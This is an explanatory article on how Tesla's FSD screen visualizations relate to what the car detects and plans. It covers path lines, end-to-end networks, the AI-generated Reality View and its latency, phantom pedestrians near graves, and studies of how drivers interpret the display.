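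Only some owners received the parking view. Not Tesla App's *Update 2023.44.30* lists it for cars without ultrasonic sensors, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla's 2023 holiday update begins rolling out* reported that many people who had looked forward to it would not get it. The view is also a poor guide to what FSD detects on the road, because it closes above parking speeds. Its colours show distance (red for near, yellow for farther away), so a surface detected with low confidence can look as solid as a brick wall. Tesla's *Park Assist*, a chapter of the Model S manual, warns that the feature does not detect pedestrians, children, cyclists, animals or anything that is moving, which are the things a driver most needs to know about and which FSD has to respond to.

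The same update introduced automatic emergency braking for general obstacles that the occupancy network detected, according to Tessie's *Version 2023.44.30.1* (2023). The only change to the driving visualization in the notes was that owners using FSD could drag a bar to make it bigger. A car could therefore brake for an obstacle on the road that its display had never drawn, even though it could draw a car park pillar in detail.

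Until version 11 in early 2023, FSD Beta drove only on city streets, and an older system took over on highways. Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes* describes the older system as more than four years old and partly reliant on networks that processed one image from one camera at a time. Owners who learned on the highway how well the drawing matched the car's behaviour were therefore learning about different software from the one that drove in town.

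### The planned path

The line ahead of the car is more directly useful than the drawn objects because it shows the car's planned path. Its appearance changed several times. The first three rows of this table follow Cristovao's guide. The last row follows Teslarati, except for the line's meaning, which is inferred from its new width.

| FSD Beta version | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10.8 | Dotted line in teal and grey | Teal: the car plans to keep moving here. Grey: it will not accelerate here |
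| 10.8 | Continuous blue line, dark and then faded | Dark: the car will accelerate. Faded: it will come to a stop |
| 10.69 | Added a mark for creeping | How far the car will edge forward to see around an obstruction |
| 11.3 | Blue band as wide as the car | How much of the road the car will take up |

Suppose a car with version 10.8 is travelling at 40 km/h towards a red light 50 metres ahead. If the line fades before the junction, the car plans to stop. If it stays dark through the junction, the driver has about four and a half seconds before the car enters it, which is enough time to brake. When the later band overlaps the centre line, it shows that the car is about to cross it, which is easy to miss with a thin line.

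According to Cristovao's guide, the display also colors vehicles blue if they are in the Tesla's intended path or soon will be, and dark grey if the Tesla is using them to guide its own driving. Chevrons in the lane mean that the Tesla is slowing because its lane is moving much faster than the ones beside it. Without them, a driver might mistake the slowdown for a fault and press the accelerator.

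But the line shows only the plan the software selects from many. At AI Day, Tesla's engineers illustrated this selection with a car entering a junction from a side street while a pedestrian crossed and another vehicle approached from the right. The software evaluated cutting in front of the pedestrian, edging into the gap between the pedestrian and the vehicle, and waiting for both to pass, and it selected waiting. The driver would see one line with a stop in it, but not the other two plans.

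The software had to make such a decision every 50 milliseconds. Calculating one option by conventional methods took 1 to 5 milliseconds, so a computer handling them one at a time could calculate only 10 to 50. Tesla trained small neural networks to do the same job in about 0.1 milliseconds, which allowed for 500. The software then scored the options on collision risk, comfort and how closely they resembled human driving.

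The line does not show how close the choice between paths was. If it was close, the line may jump from one path to another, for example from passing a parked van to stopping behind it. A driver who sees this has good reason to be ready to take over. A steady line, like a steady icon, can still be wrong. Because the system makes 20 decisions a second, a plan that looks fine at the start of a one-second glance may also have changed by the end of it.

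The drawing can also lag behind the car. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta users report visualization bug in v10.69.2* describes how, after that version, some owners found that the graphics dropped in and out of sync with the live driving data. When this happens, an outdated line on the screen doesn't show how good the current plan is.

Some of the reasons for a plan never appear on the screen. When a hedge or a parked lorry blocks the view of a side road, the software can add "ghost objects", imaginary vehicles that might be hidden there, and slow down in case one emerges. Cristovao's guide includes no symbol for them. The creep mark shows how far the car will edge forward, but not which hidden danger it is responding to, so the car can look confused when it is being cautious at an apparently empty junction.

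Tesla trained a network on occasions when FSD Beta drivers took over, and used it to estimate how likely each candidate manoeuvre was to lead to an intervention within the next few seconds. This score helped choose the path but was not displayed. Of the scores left off the screen, it would have been the most useful to a supervising driver, who had to make almost the same judgement while watching the blue line. The estimate would not have been perfect, and it may have reflected drivers' nervousness as well as real danger.

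## End-to-end driving and the AI-generated street view

FSD v12, which Tesla released in 2024, loosened the link between the objects on the screen and the car's driving decisions. Until then, the planning code was partly hand-written and used much the same objects that the display drew, plus occupancy data that the display mostly omitted. According to Tesla's release note, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), v12 replaced the city-streets software with "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips". The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code.

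The older software would list the man between the two vans as a pedestrian, and a rule might then hold the speed below 30 km/h while he was so close to the planned path. The display drew its figure from a similar entry, so a missing figure was at least a hint that the rule would not apply.

An end-to-end model doesn't need such a list. Engineers train it on clips of driving, adjusting its internal numbers until its commands resemble those of good drivers. In many clips, drivers slow down beside rows of parked vans, so the model may learn to slow down for the vans and the gap between them without separately detecting a person there. The car could then slow down when the screen shows no person. It could also keep its speed when the screen does show one, if the figure comes from an output that the driving commands don't depend on.

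The display kept its icons after v12, so some network must still have been producing object types and positions for the screen, since a graphics engine cannot draw a pickup truck from steering commands. According to TMTPost, Tesla gradually removed such hand-defined outputs from the driving process from v12 onwards. The objects on screen may still have come from some of the same camera data as the driving decisions, but the car no longer necessarily used those objects to decide how to drive.

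Tesla introduced end-to-end driving in stages, starting with city streets in version 12. Tesla North's *2024.20.15 Release Notes* (2024) lists end-to-end highway driving under v12.5.1, in July. By December, Tesla's notes for v13, in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), described an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network" and a halving of the delay between camera and controls. For part of 2024, an owner's car therefore switched from one kind of driving software to another when it left the motorway for a town, while the icons on the screen stayed the same.

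In October 2025, Elluswamy spoke at ICCV, a computer vision conference, about what the newer networks can produce besides driving commands. TMTPost's account of the talk describes generative Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs in three dimensions. Tesla's network can build such a scene, including moving vehicles and pedestrians, from a car's ordinary video in about 220 milliseconds. Engineers can train it jointly with the driving network, which encourages the parts they share to capture depth and shape, but the driving network can still produce commands without using the reconstructed scene.

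He made a similar point at another conference in June 2026, according to *特斯拉实时AI建模的端到端架构，核心技术难点在哪*, an article by the Chinese car blog 底盘研究组 (2026). He said Tesla's model goes from sensor data to its output with no hard-coded intermediate steps. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the system can generate a readable scene alongside its driving commands and does not need one to drive.

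### From camera features to video

On 21 November 2026, Tesla began releasing v15 to a first group of owners in the United States. Many people who saw videos of its Reality View assumed that Tesla had installed Unreal Engine or stitched together camera images. One Chinese blogger suspected Gaussian splatting, according to IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). Musk replied that it was AI video, generated in real time without a game engine. The release notes similarly describe a view of the surroundings from a virtual position above the car, generated by the car's own computer.

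The process starts with a vision encoder, a network that converts video from the car's cameras into features, which are long lists of numbers that summarise the scene. The encoder produces a new set 18 times a second. TMTPost explains that the features contain information about depth, outlines and motion, and even the path of a pedestrian briefly hidden by the car in front. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its Robotaxi service and its humanoid robot, Optimus. The notes for v14.3.7 in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026) mention an earlier recent upgrade to the encoder that improved its handling of 3D geometry.

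The features then go to both the driving model, which outputs steering, acceleration, braking and gear changes, and a separate network that generates the video. Musk posted that the video network has about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to TMTPost and Seyfferth's *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht* (2026).

TMTPost describes the video network as a compact version of a much larger "world model" in Tesla's data centres. Tesla's simulator there can generate matching video for all eight cameras from a series of driving commands, which lets engineers simulate rare accidents and train on scenes that no car has filmed. Musk called the world model nearly "pixel-perfect" and said it was essential for producing synthetic data. The ability to invent believable streets is ideal for that work, but it is a drawback on a driver's screen because an invented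 stretch of street looks like an observed one.

Musk called the method a conditional mean-flow model, which is related to the diffusion models behind most AI image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture emerges. At each step, it calculates the direction each pixel should change in. Because that direction keeps changing, large steps cause errors.

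To see the problem, suppose one pixel's brightness has to go from 90 in the noise to 40 in the finished picture, following the curve 40 + 50*t*², where *t* runs from 1 down to 0. At the start, the brightness is falling at a rate of 100. A single full step at that rate would give 90 − 100 = −10, which is darker than black. Ten steps, with the rate recalculated at each, give 35, and a hundred give 39.5.

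A mean-flow model instead learns the average rate over the whole path, which here is 50, so one step gives the right answer, 90 − 50 = 40. This makes video generation fast enough for a car because the network runs once or a few times per result instead of dozens of times. TMTPost traces the idea to MeanFlow, a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT published in May 2025.

Tesla's generator also starts each new picture from the previous one rather than from pure noise. It adds some noise to the previous picture, then removes the noise, guided by the newest features. This makes the job easier and keeps buildings and trees from changing appearance from one moment to the next. It also means that what the screen shows depends partly on what it showed before, which the driving branch never receives.

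The generator runs on half of one accelerator, a processor for neural networks that Tesla calls TRIP. The Hardware 4 computer has two chips with three accelerators each, so the generator uses a twelfth of the total. Musk said that only half an accelerator was left after the other networks were allocated. Elluswamy said that Reality View needs less computation than the old display. According to TMTPost, this is because the encoder does the most computationally demanding part, and the car already has to run the encoder to drive.

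These limits affect only the picture. If a distant cyclist looks smudged on the screen, the cause may be the small generator. The driving branch still works from the full set of features.

### How old the picture is

The timing figures from Musk's posts fit together neatly. With 18 sets of features a second, one encoder cycle lasts about 56 milliseconds. The generator takes four cycles to make a clip of eight frames, and the screen plays the frames at 36 a second:

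4 ÷ 18 s = 8 ÷ 36 s ≈ 0.222 s

Each clip therefore ends just as the next one is ready, so the video runs without a pause. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers about 6.7 metres in those 222 milliseconds.

The delay between the road and the screen is a separate quantity, and any figure for it is an estimate. The blogger 常青-CQ (2026), in *元戎推出reality view 特斯拉延迟0.22秒马斯克称可再降35%*, puts it at about 0.22 seconds, the length of one clip, which is plausible as a minimum. The table follows the man between the vans, assuming that the generator takes the latest features, works on them for four full cycles and uses nothing newer until the clip is finished. It leaves out the time needed by the cameras, encoder and screen, which would add to the delay.

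| Time | On the road and in the computer | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The generator starts clip A | An earlier clip, without the man |
| 50 ms | The man steps into the road | Still the earlier clip |
| 56 ms | New features include him, and the driving branch can use them | Still the earlier clip |
| 222 ms | The generator starts clip B, using features that include him | Clip A begins, without the man |
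| 444 ms | The generator finishes clip B | Clip B begins, and the man appears |

In this example, the man appears on the screen 394 milliseconds after stepping out, and a car at 40 km/h travels 4.4 metres in that time. The delay would have been about 222 milliseconds if he had stepped out just before the generator started clip A, and the estimate ranges from 0.22 to 0.44 seconds. The driving branch doesn't wait for the video, so the car could begin to brake for him more than a third of a second before he appears on the screen. A driver looking through the windscreen would also see him before the screen showed him.

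Musk has acknowledged that the delay is fairly high, according to *不靠遊戲引擎 特斯拉車機即時生成路況* (Yam News, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the posts. He blamed limited computing power and expected to cut the delay by about 35 per cent by feeding newer features into the generator while it is still working on a clip. This remedy suggests that the generator currently works from features that are out of date by the time it finishes. The cut would reduce a delay of 222 milliseconds to about 144 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 4.3 metres.

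Under the same assumption, the generator receives new information only four and a half times a second, once per clip, and fills in the other frames by continuing the movement in the data it already has. That works well for a van at a steady speed but badly for someone who has just changed direction. The video looks equally smooth in both cases, which hides the problem.

### One encoder, two branches

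Several reports treat Reality View as showing what the driving model perceives. TMTPost writes that the puddles, potholes and obstacles on the screen are what the model is actually recognising at that moment. 底盘研究组 says the picture directly reflects the AI's understanding of its surroundings, and Yam News draws the same conclusion from the shared features. *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* (deCourville, 2026) says more cautiously that the view can help owners understand how the car perceives the world.

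The design that Musk described supports a weaker claim. Both branches receive the same features, but each learns separately which of them to use. Suppose the features for the gap between the vans include a value of 0.8 for "upright figure" and 0.1 for "moving towards the road". Real features aren't labelled this neatly, but the same principle applies. The generator can draw a man from the first value alone, while the driving branch might give most of its weight to the second. The driver would then see a sharp picture of the man, generated from the same features that the driving branch received, but the car would not slow down for him.

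Engineers also judge the two branches by different standards, the driving branch by how the car drives and the generator by how good the video looks. A chain lying across the lane might cover 200 of a screen's two million pixels, or 0.01 per cent. If training averages the error over the whole picture, replacing the chain with plain asphalt barely increases the generator's error, even though driving over the chain could burst a tyre. Tesla says v15 is better at detecting debris, including chains, but even if the car responds to debris better, the picture may not show it more reliably.

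According to TMTPost, the first testers of the AI-generated street view found lawns, trees, buildings and reflections on bodywork very realistic, but the lettering on road signs drifted and changed shape as the car passed. The likely reason is that the encoder captures what a sign means but the generator fails to reproduce the fine strokes. An owner who sees a garbled speed limit on the screen therefore can't conclude that the car has misread it.

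Research on robots gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that convincing video and competent action need partly different information. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flex-π*, built a model that handles images, 3D geometry, object information and robot actions in one shared space. The model can produce actions without generating any images, so sharing a space does not make the actions depend on the picture. They also point out that models trained mainly to reproduce pixels get no explicit signal about geometry or what the objects are, and a robot needs both to handle things. Their model beat the strongest alternatives by up to two to six times on difficult two-armed tasks.

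Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026) supports a good argument on the other side. It describes a model that generates video and also serves as the foundation for controlling robots, which the company and its partner have tested at Audi. Black Forest Labs argues that a model capable of both must have learned how the world behaves. If so, whatever makes Tesla's features good for generating a street view should also make them useful for driving. The parallel is loose, however, because the robot controller was built on the video model itself, while Tesla's two branches separate after the encoder.

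Even without that parallel, Reality View probably reflects the driving system more closely than the icons did between v12 and v14. If the encoder misses something completely because of glare or a dirty lens, both branches miss it too. The generated picture also shows more of what the encoder has captured, because the generator doesn't have to match objects to a library of stock models. A horse-drawn carriage could look roughly like a carriage, and a mattress in the road would not have to appear as generic debris.

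That advantage applies mainly to people and objects that appear in the picture. If a real pedestrian appears, the features almost certainly contained something about him, either then or a moment earlier. If he is absent, the encoder may have missed him, or the generator may have left him out. Tesla could test how closely the picture and the driving are linked by weakening the part of the features that represents a pedestrian and checking whether the picture and the braking change together. Outsiders can't run that test, and according to TMTPost, Tesla has not published the encoder's size or internal structure.

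### Places the cameras cannot see

The virtual camera looks down from above the car, where Tesla has no real camera. Its view includes the roofs of vans, the ground behind them and the far side of a hedge. The car's cameras can't see some of these surfaces, so the generator has to fill them in from its draft, from hints in the features or from learned patterns of what streets look like.

An ordinary surround-view parking display stitches together flat camera images, which TMTPost notes stretch and warp when the viewpoint rises. The distortion is ugly, but drivers can tell from it that no camera filmed the scene from that viewpoint. Reality View can show the same scene from any angle without obvious distortion.

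Chen (2026), in *From Feed-Forward to Flow*, describes two ways that neural networks handle missing information in 3D scenes. Networks that reconstruct a scene in one pass average the possibilities into a blur, while networks that generate it invent "plausible but scene-inconsistent detail". Chen also found that when generation takes several steps, the invented detail matches the real scene better as the available images show more of it. The study did not cover Tesla's system, but if Tesla's generator behaves similarly, its picture will be most accurate where the cameras have a clear view and least accurate behind parked vehicles, where a driver has most reason to want help.

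For a supervising driver, the blur would be the safer failure, because it looks uncertain. If the nearer of the two vans hid the man completely, the icon display would show plain grey between them. Reality View might generate a few metres of asphalt, a kerb and a shadow, since most gaps between parked vans are empty. Neither image contains information about what is in the gap, but the driver can see that the grey is blank, whereas the generated street looks as if the car has checked and found nobody there.

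Using the previous picture as a draft helps in some places. If a van blocks the view of pavement that the cameras saw clearly a second ago, the generator can carry that pavement over instead of guessing what is there. But a person may have walked onto it since.

### First drives and first objections

By early December 2026, only early-access owners with Hardware 4 had Reality View. Musk expected a wider release that month with Tesla's annual holiday update. Owners can fill the screen with the view or the map, or split the screen between them. According to 常青-CQ, the Chinese driver-assistance company DeepRoute had introduced a similar view by 25 November.

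Sawyer Merritt's 25-minute drive, which Nedelea describes, shows most clearly what the new view adds for a supervising driver. While FSD was parking, Merritt could see which space it had chosen. Tapping a different space did nothing, so Merritt switched to manual driving, selected the space and turned FSD back on. The car then parked there. On this drive, selecting a space worked only with FSD off, although IT之家 had reported that owners could direct the car by tapping a destination in the picture.

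Nedelea thought that this manoeuvre made a good case for the new graphics, but much of the benefit came from the marked parking space rather than the realistic street around it. The same is true of the floating arrow that shows which exit the car will take from a roundabout. Like the red stop line in 2020, both show the driver what the car is about to do while there is still time to intervene, and Tesla could have added either to the grey icons.

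The driving also changed in v15, which makes the on-screen picture harder to judge. Tesla says the new version handles safety-critical situations 25 times better, but Nedelea points out that the company has not given the starting figure or the conditions. Merritt found v15 more cautious around pedestrians than v14. An owner who gets a far more detailed display and more careful driving in the same update may easily conclude that the display proves the car is more careful.

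Much of the early reaction was to how the generated view looks. In *Tesla rolls out new 'Reality Mode' update in FSD v15*, Wilson (2026) called the view a very neat party trick and reported that drivers compared it to the video game series Grand Theft Auto. In *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, DaSilva (2026) also considered it a party trick but objected that watching it takes a driver's eyes off the road.

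The objection is serious for a Level 2 system. A moving, detailed picture gives drivers more to look at than a few grey boxes, yet they can see everything important in it sooner through the windscreen. The cabin camera warns drivers who keep looking away, but during a single one-second glance at 40 km/h, the car travels 11 of the 25 metres to the man between the vans. It is not known whether drivers look at Reality View for longer than they looked at the icons, because finding out would require eye-movement recordings and the view had been in cars for only two weeks.

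Drivers have more reason to look at the view in a car park, where speeds are low and walls and pillars are hard to see from the driver's seat. deCourville mentions that it can also help owners find a space when they are driving the car themselves. The delay still matters there, because at 5 km/h the car moves about 30 centimetres in 222 milliseconds, which may be all the room left between the bumper and a pillar.

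## Why objects flicker, appear from nothing or go missing

Most Teslas still draw icons, and owners can easily see some of the errors. An icon may flicker or appear where the road is empty, and a person in plain view may have no icon. The causes are much harder to see. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher then at Duke University, commented on owners' videos of FSD Beta 9 in Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*. She said that the car clearly had trouble detecting objects, classifying them or both, but that the exact problem was hard to identify from video.

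Tesla has confirmed one cause of unsteady icons, a bug in the software that draws them. Most other explanations are based on how camera perception generally works, so they are likely but unproven for any particular Tesla.

### Flicker

A detector scores many patches of each image, including patches that contain nothing of interest, so the software needs a threshold score below which it draws nothing. If the threshold is 0.5 and a motionless pedestrian under a dim street lamp scores 0.48, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.55 in four successive frames, the display leaves the pedestrian out, draws them, drops them and draws them again, although the score never changes by more than 0.08. At 36 frames a second, the rate of Tesla's cameras in 2022, the four frames last a ninth of a second.

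Engineers have two common remedies. One is to set separate thresholds, with a higher score needed to appear than to stay. The other is to wait until several frames in a row give the same result. The table applies both to the same pedestrian, with two more frames added. The separate thresholds are 0.52 to appear and 0.45 to stay. Under the three-frame rule, an object appears after three frames in a row above 0.5 and disappears after three in a row below.

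| Frame | Score | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | Three-frame rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 2 | 0.53 | Drawn | Drawn | Hidden |
| 3 | 0.47 | Hidden | Drawn | Hidden |
| 4 | 0.55 | Drawn | Drawn | Hidden |
| 5 | 0.56 | Drawn | Drawn | Hidden |
| 6 | 0.58 | Drawn | Drawn | Drawn |

Separate thresholds stop the flicker here without any delay, because the score of 0.53 is high enough for the figure to appear in frame 2. If the upper threshold were 0.54, the figure would appear in frame 4, which is 56 milliseconds later. The three-frame rule delays a figure by at least two frames, or 56 milliseconds. In this case the dip in frame 3 restarts the count, so the figure appears four frames, or 111 milliseconds, late. A car at 40 km/h travels 1.2 metres in that time. The rule also keeps a figure on the screen for two extra frames after its score drops.

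The detector's scores are the same in all three columns, and only the filtering differs. An owner comparing the displays would probably think the steadier ones belonged to a car with better perception, but the three-frame version shows the pedestrian last.

Longer gaps can come from tracking. When a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second passes behind a parked lorry 10 metres long, the cameras of a Tesla waiting at a junction may lose sight of the cyclist for about two seconds. If the software deletes a track after half a second without a detection, the icon disappears for a second and a half and then returns as a new object. The new track has no history, so its first estimate of the cyclist's direction may be poor, and the icon may swing round before it settles. Keeping the old track for longer would avoid the gap, but the display would keep showing a moving cyclist even if the real one had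 stopped behind the lorry.

Competition between possible object types probably changed the carriage's icon near Zurich, and it can also make an object vanish. For someone pushing a bicycle, a detector might give 0.46 for "pedestrian", 0.44 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "nothing there". The combined probability that someone is present is 90 per cent, but if the display requires 0.5 for a single type, it draws nobody. When the scores shift slightly to 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.39 for "cyclist", a pedestrian appears.

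Neighbouring cameras may give different positions for the same object where their views meet. If one places an overtaking van 10 metres away and the next places it at 11.5 metres, the display may briefly show two vans, or one van that jumps 1.5 metres as it passes between the views. Such jumps were probably more common with Tesla's older highway software, which did part of its processing one camera at a time, than with the later networks.

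### A four-year-old bug

The only confirmed cause is a bug in rendering, the step that turns finished data into a picture, rather than in detection. In October 2024, owners who installed FSD 12.5.6 found that the cars on their screens moved far more smoothly. *Tesla just fixed a four-year-old bug with Full Self-Driving visualization* (Klender, 2024) reports that these cars had jumped, rotated and almost vibrated in earlier versions. Owners first thought that Tesla was devoting more processing power to the drawing, according to *FSD 12.5.6* (Tesla Oracle, 2024). Elluswamy then explained that Tesla had fixed "a four year old bug in the rendering".

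Elluswamy's short reply did not explain the bug, but drawing software can make accurate data look unsteady. Suppose new positions arrive 36 times a second and the screen redraws 60 times a second. Every three positions then have to cover five redraws, so some stay on the screen for two redraws and others for one. Unless the software calculates the positions in between, a car moving steadily will seem to stutter.

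Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 12.5.6 Brings Smoother Visuals, Fixes 4-Year Old Bug* (2024) reports a remark by the tester AI DRIVR that vehicles now seemed to update faster than road markings. If so, a single picture can show vehicles and road markings as they were at different times. The fix appeared to be only for Hardware 4, and it was unclear whether Hardware 3 cars would get it. Two owners following the same lorry could therefore see it move smoothly on one screen and shake on the other solely because of differences in the drawing software.

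Anyone who took the shaking as a sign of uncertain detection was at least partly wrong, possibly for four years. The smoother motion in FSD 12.5.6 is not evidence that the car detects traffic better either, though that version may also have improved detection.

A similar fault in FSD Beta 10.69.2 put the graphics out of sync with live data. Teslascope, an independent service that tracks Tesla's software, said the fault did not affect the driving, according to Teslarati.

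### People in empty cemeteries

The best-known phantom objects are the people that Teslas have drawn in empty cemeteries. Gizmodo's *Apparently Some of You Need a Halloween Reminder* revisits a 2021 TikTok video, viewed 23 million times, in which the car seems to have mistaken a vase of flowers beside a grave for a pedestrian. CleanTechnica (2022) describes a drive through Greenwood Cemetery in Orlando, Florida, in which a Model 3 displayed pedestrians, a motorcyclist, a cyclist and two dogs on an empty road. MotorBiscuit describes a 2023 video in which the on-screen figures turned round, walked towards the car and multiplied.

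A later night-time video by TikTok creator Evan Era is more informative because it also shows the car's actual surroundings. According to InsideEVs' *‘I Was NOT Expecting This To Work’*, one figure beside the car vanished and returned several times, and another seemed to walk past a few feet in front. When Era pointed the camera at the cemetery, nobody was there, but a large rectangular headstone faced the car and another stood with its narrow side visible. The display had probably drawn the stones as people.

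Several drivers filmed the same fault over more than four years, so a hoax or a broken sensor is unlikely to explain all of it. These videos are entertainment, however, and Gizmodo notes that Era had already made a sponsored one in which Halloween decorations allegedly appeared as people. IFLScience considered both faulty sensors and software misreading a real object. Hilotin's *Teslas driving through cemeteries 'pick up human bodies'* attributes the figures to headstones, statues and shadows.

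CleanTechnica's editor wondered whether Tesla had hidden a joke in the software, as it has done elsewhere. A similar case from another manufacturer makes that less likely. InsideEVs reports that an L9, made by the Chinese company Li Auto, also displayed pedestrians and cyclists who weren't there when it was near a graveyard. Li Auto blamed the limits of what current sensors can recognise and said it was "not a supernatural event".

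Many headstones are upright, narrow and about as wide as a person's shoulders. A detector trained mainly on street scenes has had many examples of people with that outline and few of headstones. Cemeteries also contain unusually many objects that it could mistake for people. If each headstone has a 1 per cent chance of appearing as a person, a car that passes 200 of them has an 87 per cent chance of showing at least one phantom. On a street with five similar objects, the chance is about 5 per cent. Drivers who see no phantoms are also unlikely to post a video.

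Errors in estimated distance can make a headstone appear to walk. Suppose the car creeps forward at 2 metres per second, which should bring a stone 1 metre closer in half a second. If the software's estimate instead drops from 8 metres to 6.4, the stone appears to have moved the extra 0.6 metres towards the car, at 1.2 metres per second. That is a normal walking pace, and according to Cristovao, the display animates walking pedestrians.

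Filtering does little to remove phantoms of this kind. Suppose random noise produced a false pedestrian in one frame out of 100. At 36 frames a second, a single threshold would show one about every three seconds. If the errors were independent, requiring a detection in three consecutive frames would reduce this to about one every eight hours. But a headstone looks nearly the same in each frame, so the detector is likely to repeat its mistake, and the false pedestrian will pass the three-frame rule.

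### Posters, reflections and shadows

Phantom pedestrians can also come from pictures of people. How large something looks to a camera depends on its height divided by its distance. A person 3.6 metres tall on an advertisement 40 metres away gives 3.6 ÷ 40 = 0.09, and a real person 1.8 metres tall at 20 metres gives the same ratio. Software that assumed a normal human height would place a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, perhaps in the middle of the road. Other clues, such as where the feet meet the ground, can correct the error, but parked cars may hide those clues.

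In a shop window, the reflection of someone standing 3 metres in front of the glass looks like a person 3 metres behind it. The display may then show two pedestrians, one of them inside the shop.

These examples apply to cameras in general. For Teslas, OECD's *Tesla AI Sensor Malfunctions Cause Phantom Pedestrian and Vehicle Detections* (2021) mentions phantom pedestrians and vehicles in tunnels and graveyards. Reflections are a plausible cause in tunnels, which have lamps and shiny walls, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of drivers' reports, so it is weak evidence for any particular cause. Not Tesla App's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking' complaints* reports that the software can mistake shadows and underpasses for the side of a truck, but it offers this as an explanation for sudden braking, not for icons on the screen.

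### Real objects with no icon

Tesla could remove many phantoms by raising the threshold, but more real people would then be missing from the screen. For example, if a car passed 100 pedestrians and 1,000 objects that look slightly like pedestrians, it might draw 99 of the pedestrians and 60 of the objects with a threshold of 0.3, but 95 and 10 with a threshold of 0.5. The higher threshold would remove 50 phantoms and four real people. Gizmodo considers drawing a false pedestrian a better error than mistaking a person for an object, but a screen full of phantoms would soon be useless to the driver.

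Sometimes the software detects nothing because the image holds too little information. Low sun can cause this by exceeding the brightness range a camera can record. Suppose the camera records values from 0 to 255, and glare raises a pedestrian's coat to 300 and the road behind it to 400. The camera stores both as 255, so the coat's outline disappears and no later step can recover it from that frame.

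Poor visibility has been a factor in serious crashes. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of FSD after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, by which time it listed nine crashes. These crashes make it plausible that glare and fog also remove people from the display, but they do not prove it, because a car can hit something that its screen shows.

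A detector can also miss something in clear view. A popular video showed a Tesla on Autopilot facing a wall painted to look like the road ahead, and a creator named Kyle Paul later repeated the test with FSD. Not a Tesla App reports that a Hardware 4 Cybertruck stopped, but the driver of a Hardware 3 Model Y had to intervene every time. The site concluded that the Model Y could not detect the wall, which would mean the car had no wall to show on its screen. It suggested that the Cybertruck's newer software and sharper cameras might explain the difference. TMTPost puts the main front camera at 1.2 megapixels in Hardware 3 cars and 5 megapixels in Hardware 4 cars. With the same field of view, a distant pedestrian would be about twice as many pixels tall in the Hardware 4 image.

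In other cases the software has detected the object but the display omits it. A man between two vans might get a confidence score of 0.42, which is below a display threshold of 0.5 but may still be enough to influence the driving. The object may also be outside the area that the display covers. If the display extended 60 metres behind the car, a motorcycle approaching 15 metres per second faster than the Tesla would appear only four seconds before it drew level. The numbers in both examples are invented. According to Tesla's manual, drivers also see fewer types of object when the panel is narrow.

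The display may also have no model for an object. Cristovao wrote in a 2022 guide that the display showed other animals of about a dog's size as dogs. A sheep could therefore appear as a dog, while a horse might appear as something else or not at all.

Tesla has also chosen not to display some of what the software detects. Elluswamy said in 2022 that this included general obstacles found by the occupancy network, and this choice is the best-documented reason for a missing object. It may explain some of the monorail columns and pillars missing from the display in owners' videos of later versions, but not those missing in the Beta 9 videos if the software at that time could not detect them.

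### The same errors in a generated picture

Reality View should flicker much less than the icons, apart from the drifting letters on road signs, because its generator starts from the previous picture. Much like a three-frame rule, this steadies the image by giving weight to recent frames. A pedestrian whose features are faint in one frame can stay on the screen because he was there a moment ago. For the same reason, he could remain there briefly after stepping out of sight.

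Cemeteries may cause fewer phantoms, because the generator can draw a headstone as a headstone instead of using the most similar icon. But its mistakes will be harder to recognise. The pedestrian icon is always the same grey figure, and a driver who sees it beside a grave can guess that the software has misread the stone. If the generator drew an ambiguous upright shape as a person, it would also have to add clothes, hair and a shadow that no camera had recorded.

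Position errors could also become less obvious. When the old display shows a van 4 metres too near or too far, the van's icon may overlap the car in front or sit across a lane line, and the driver can see that something is wrong. A generator learns to produce scenes that look natural, and may move the shadow and the gap between the vehicles to suit the wrong position, so that nothing on the screen looks out of place.

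A missing cyclist on an open road would be the hardest error to notice, because Reality View would fill the spot with ordinary asphalt, as it might fill the gap between the two vans. How often this happens is unknown, partly because a driver can notice the omission only by seeing the real cyclist.

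## How owners read the display

Owners who watch the display every day soon develop rules for reading it. They assume that the car has detected a cyclist and will leave room if the cyclist appears on the screen, and that it has detected nobody if the cyclist is missing. They read flicker as uncertainty, and a steadier picture after an update as a sign that the car now drives better. When an icon appears before they have noticed the real cyclist, they conclude that the car detects more than people do.

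Drivers have clearly expressed some of these readings in interviews, but there is little evidence for others. Many remarks about what the car "saw" are really about how it drove.

### The interviews

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one set of interviews, which Nordhoff and colleagues held on Zoom with 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Eighty-two per cent of the drivers used both Autopilot and FSD Beta, and the rest had only Autopilot. On average, drivers had used Autopilot for about 27 months and FSD Beta for eight.

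Several papers draw on the transcripts. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) examines trust and feelings of safety. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) examines why drivers switch the system off. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) compares the car's manoeuvres with what drivers wanted it to do. Each driver keeps the same number across the papers, such as R087, so readers can compare one person's remarks on different subjects.

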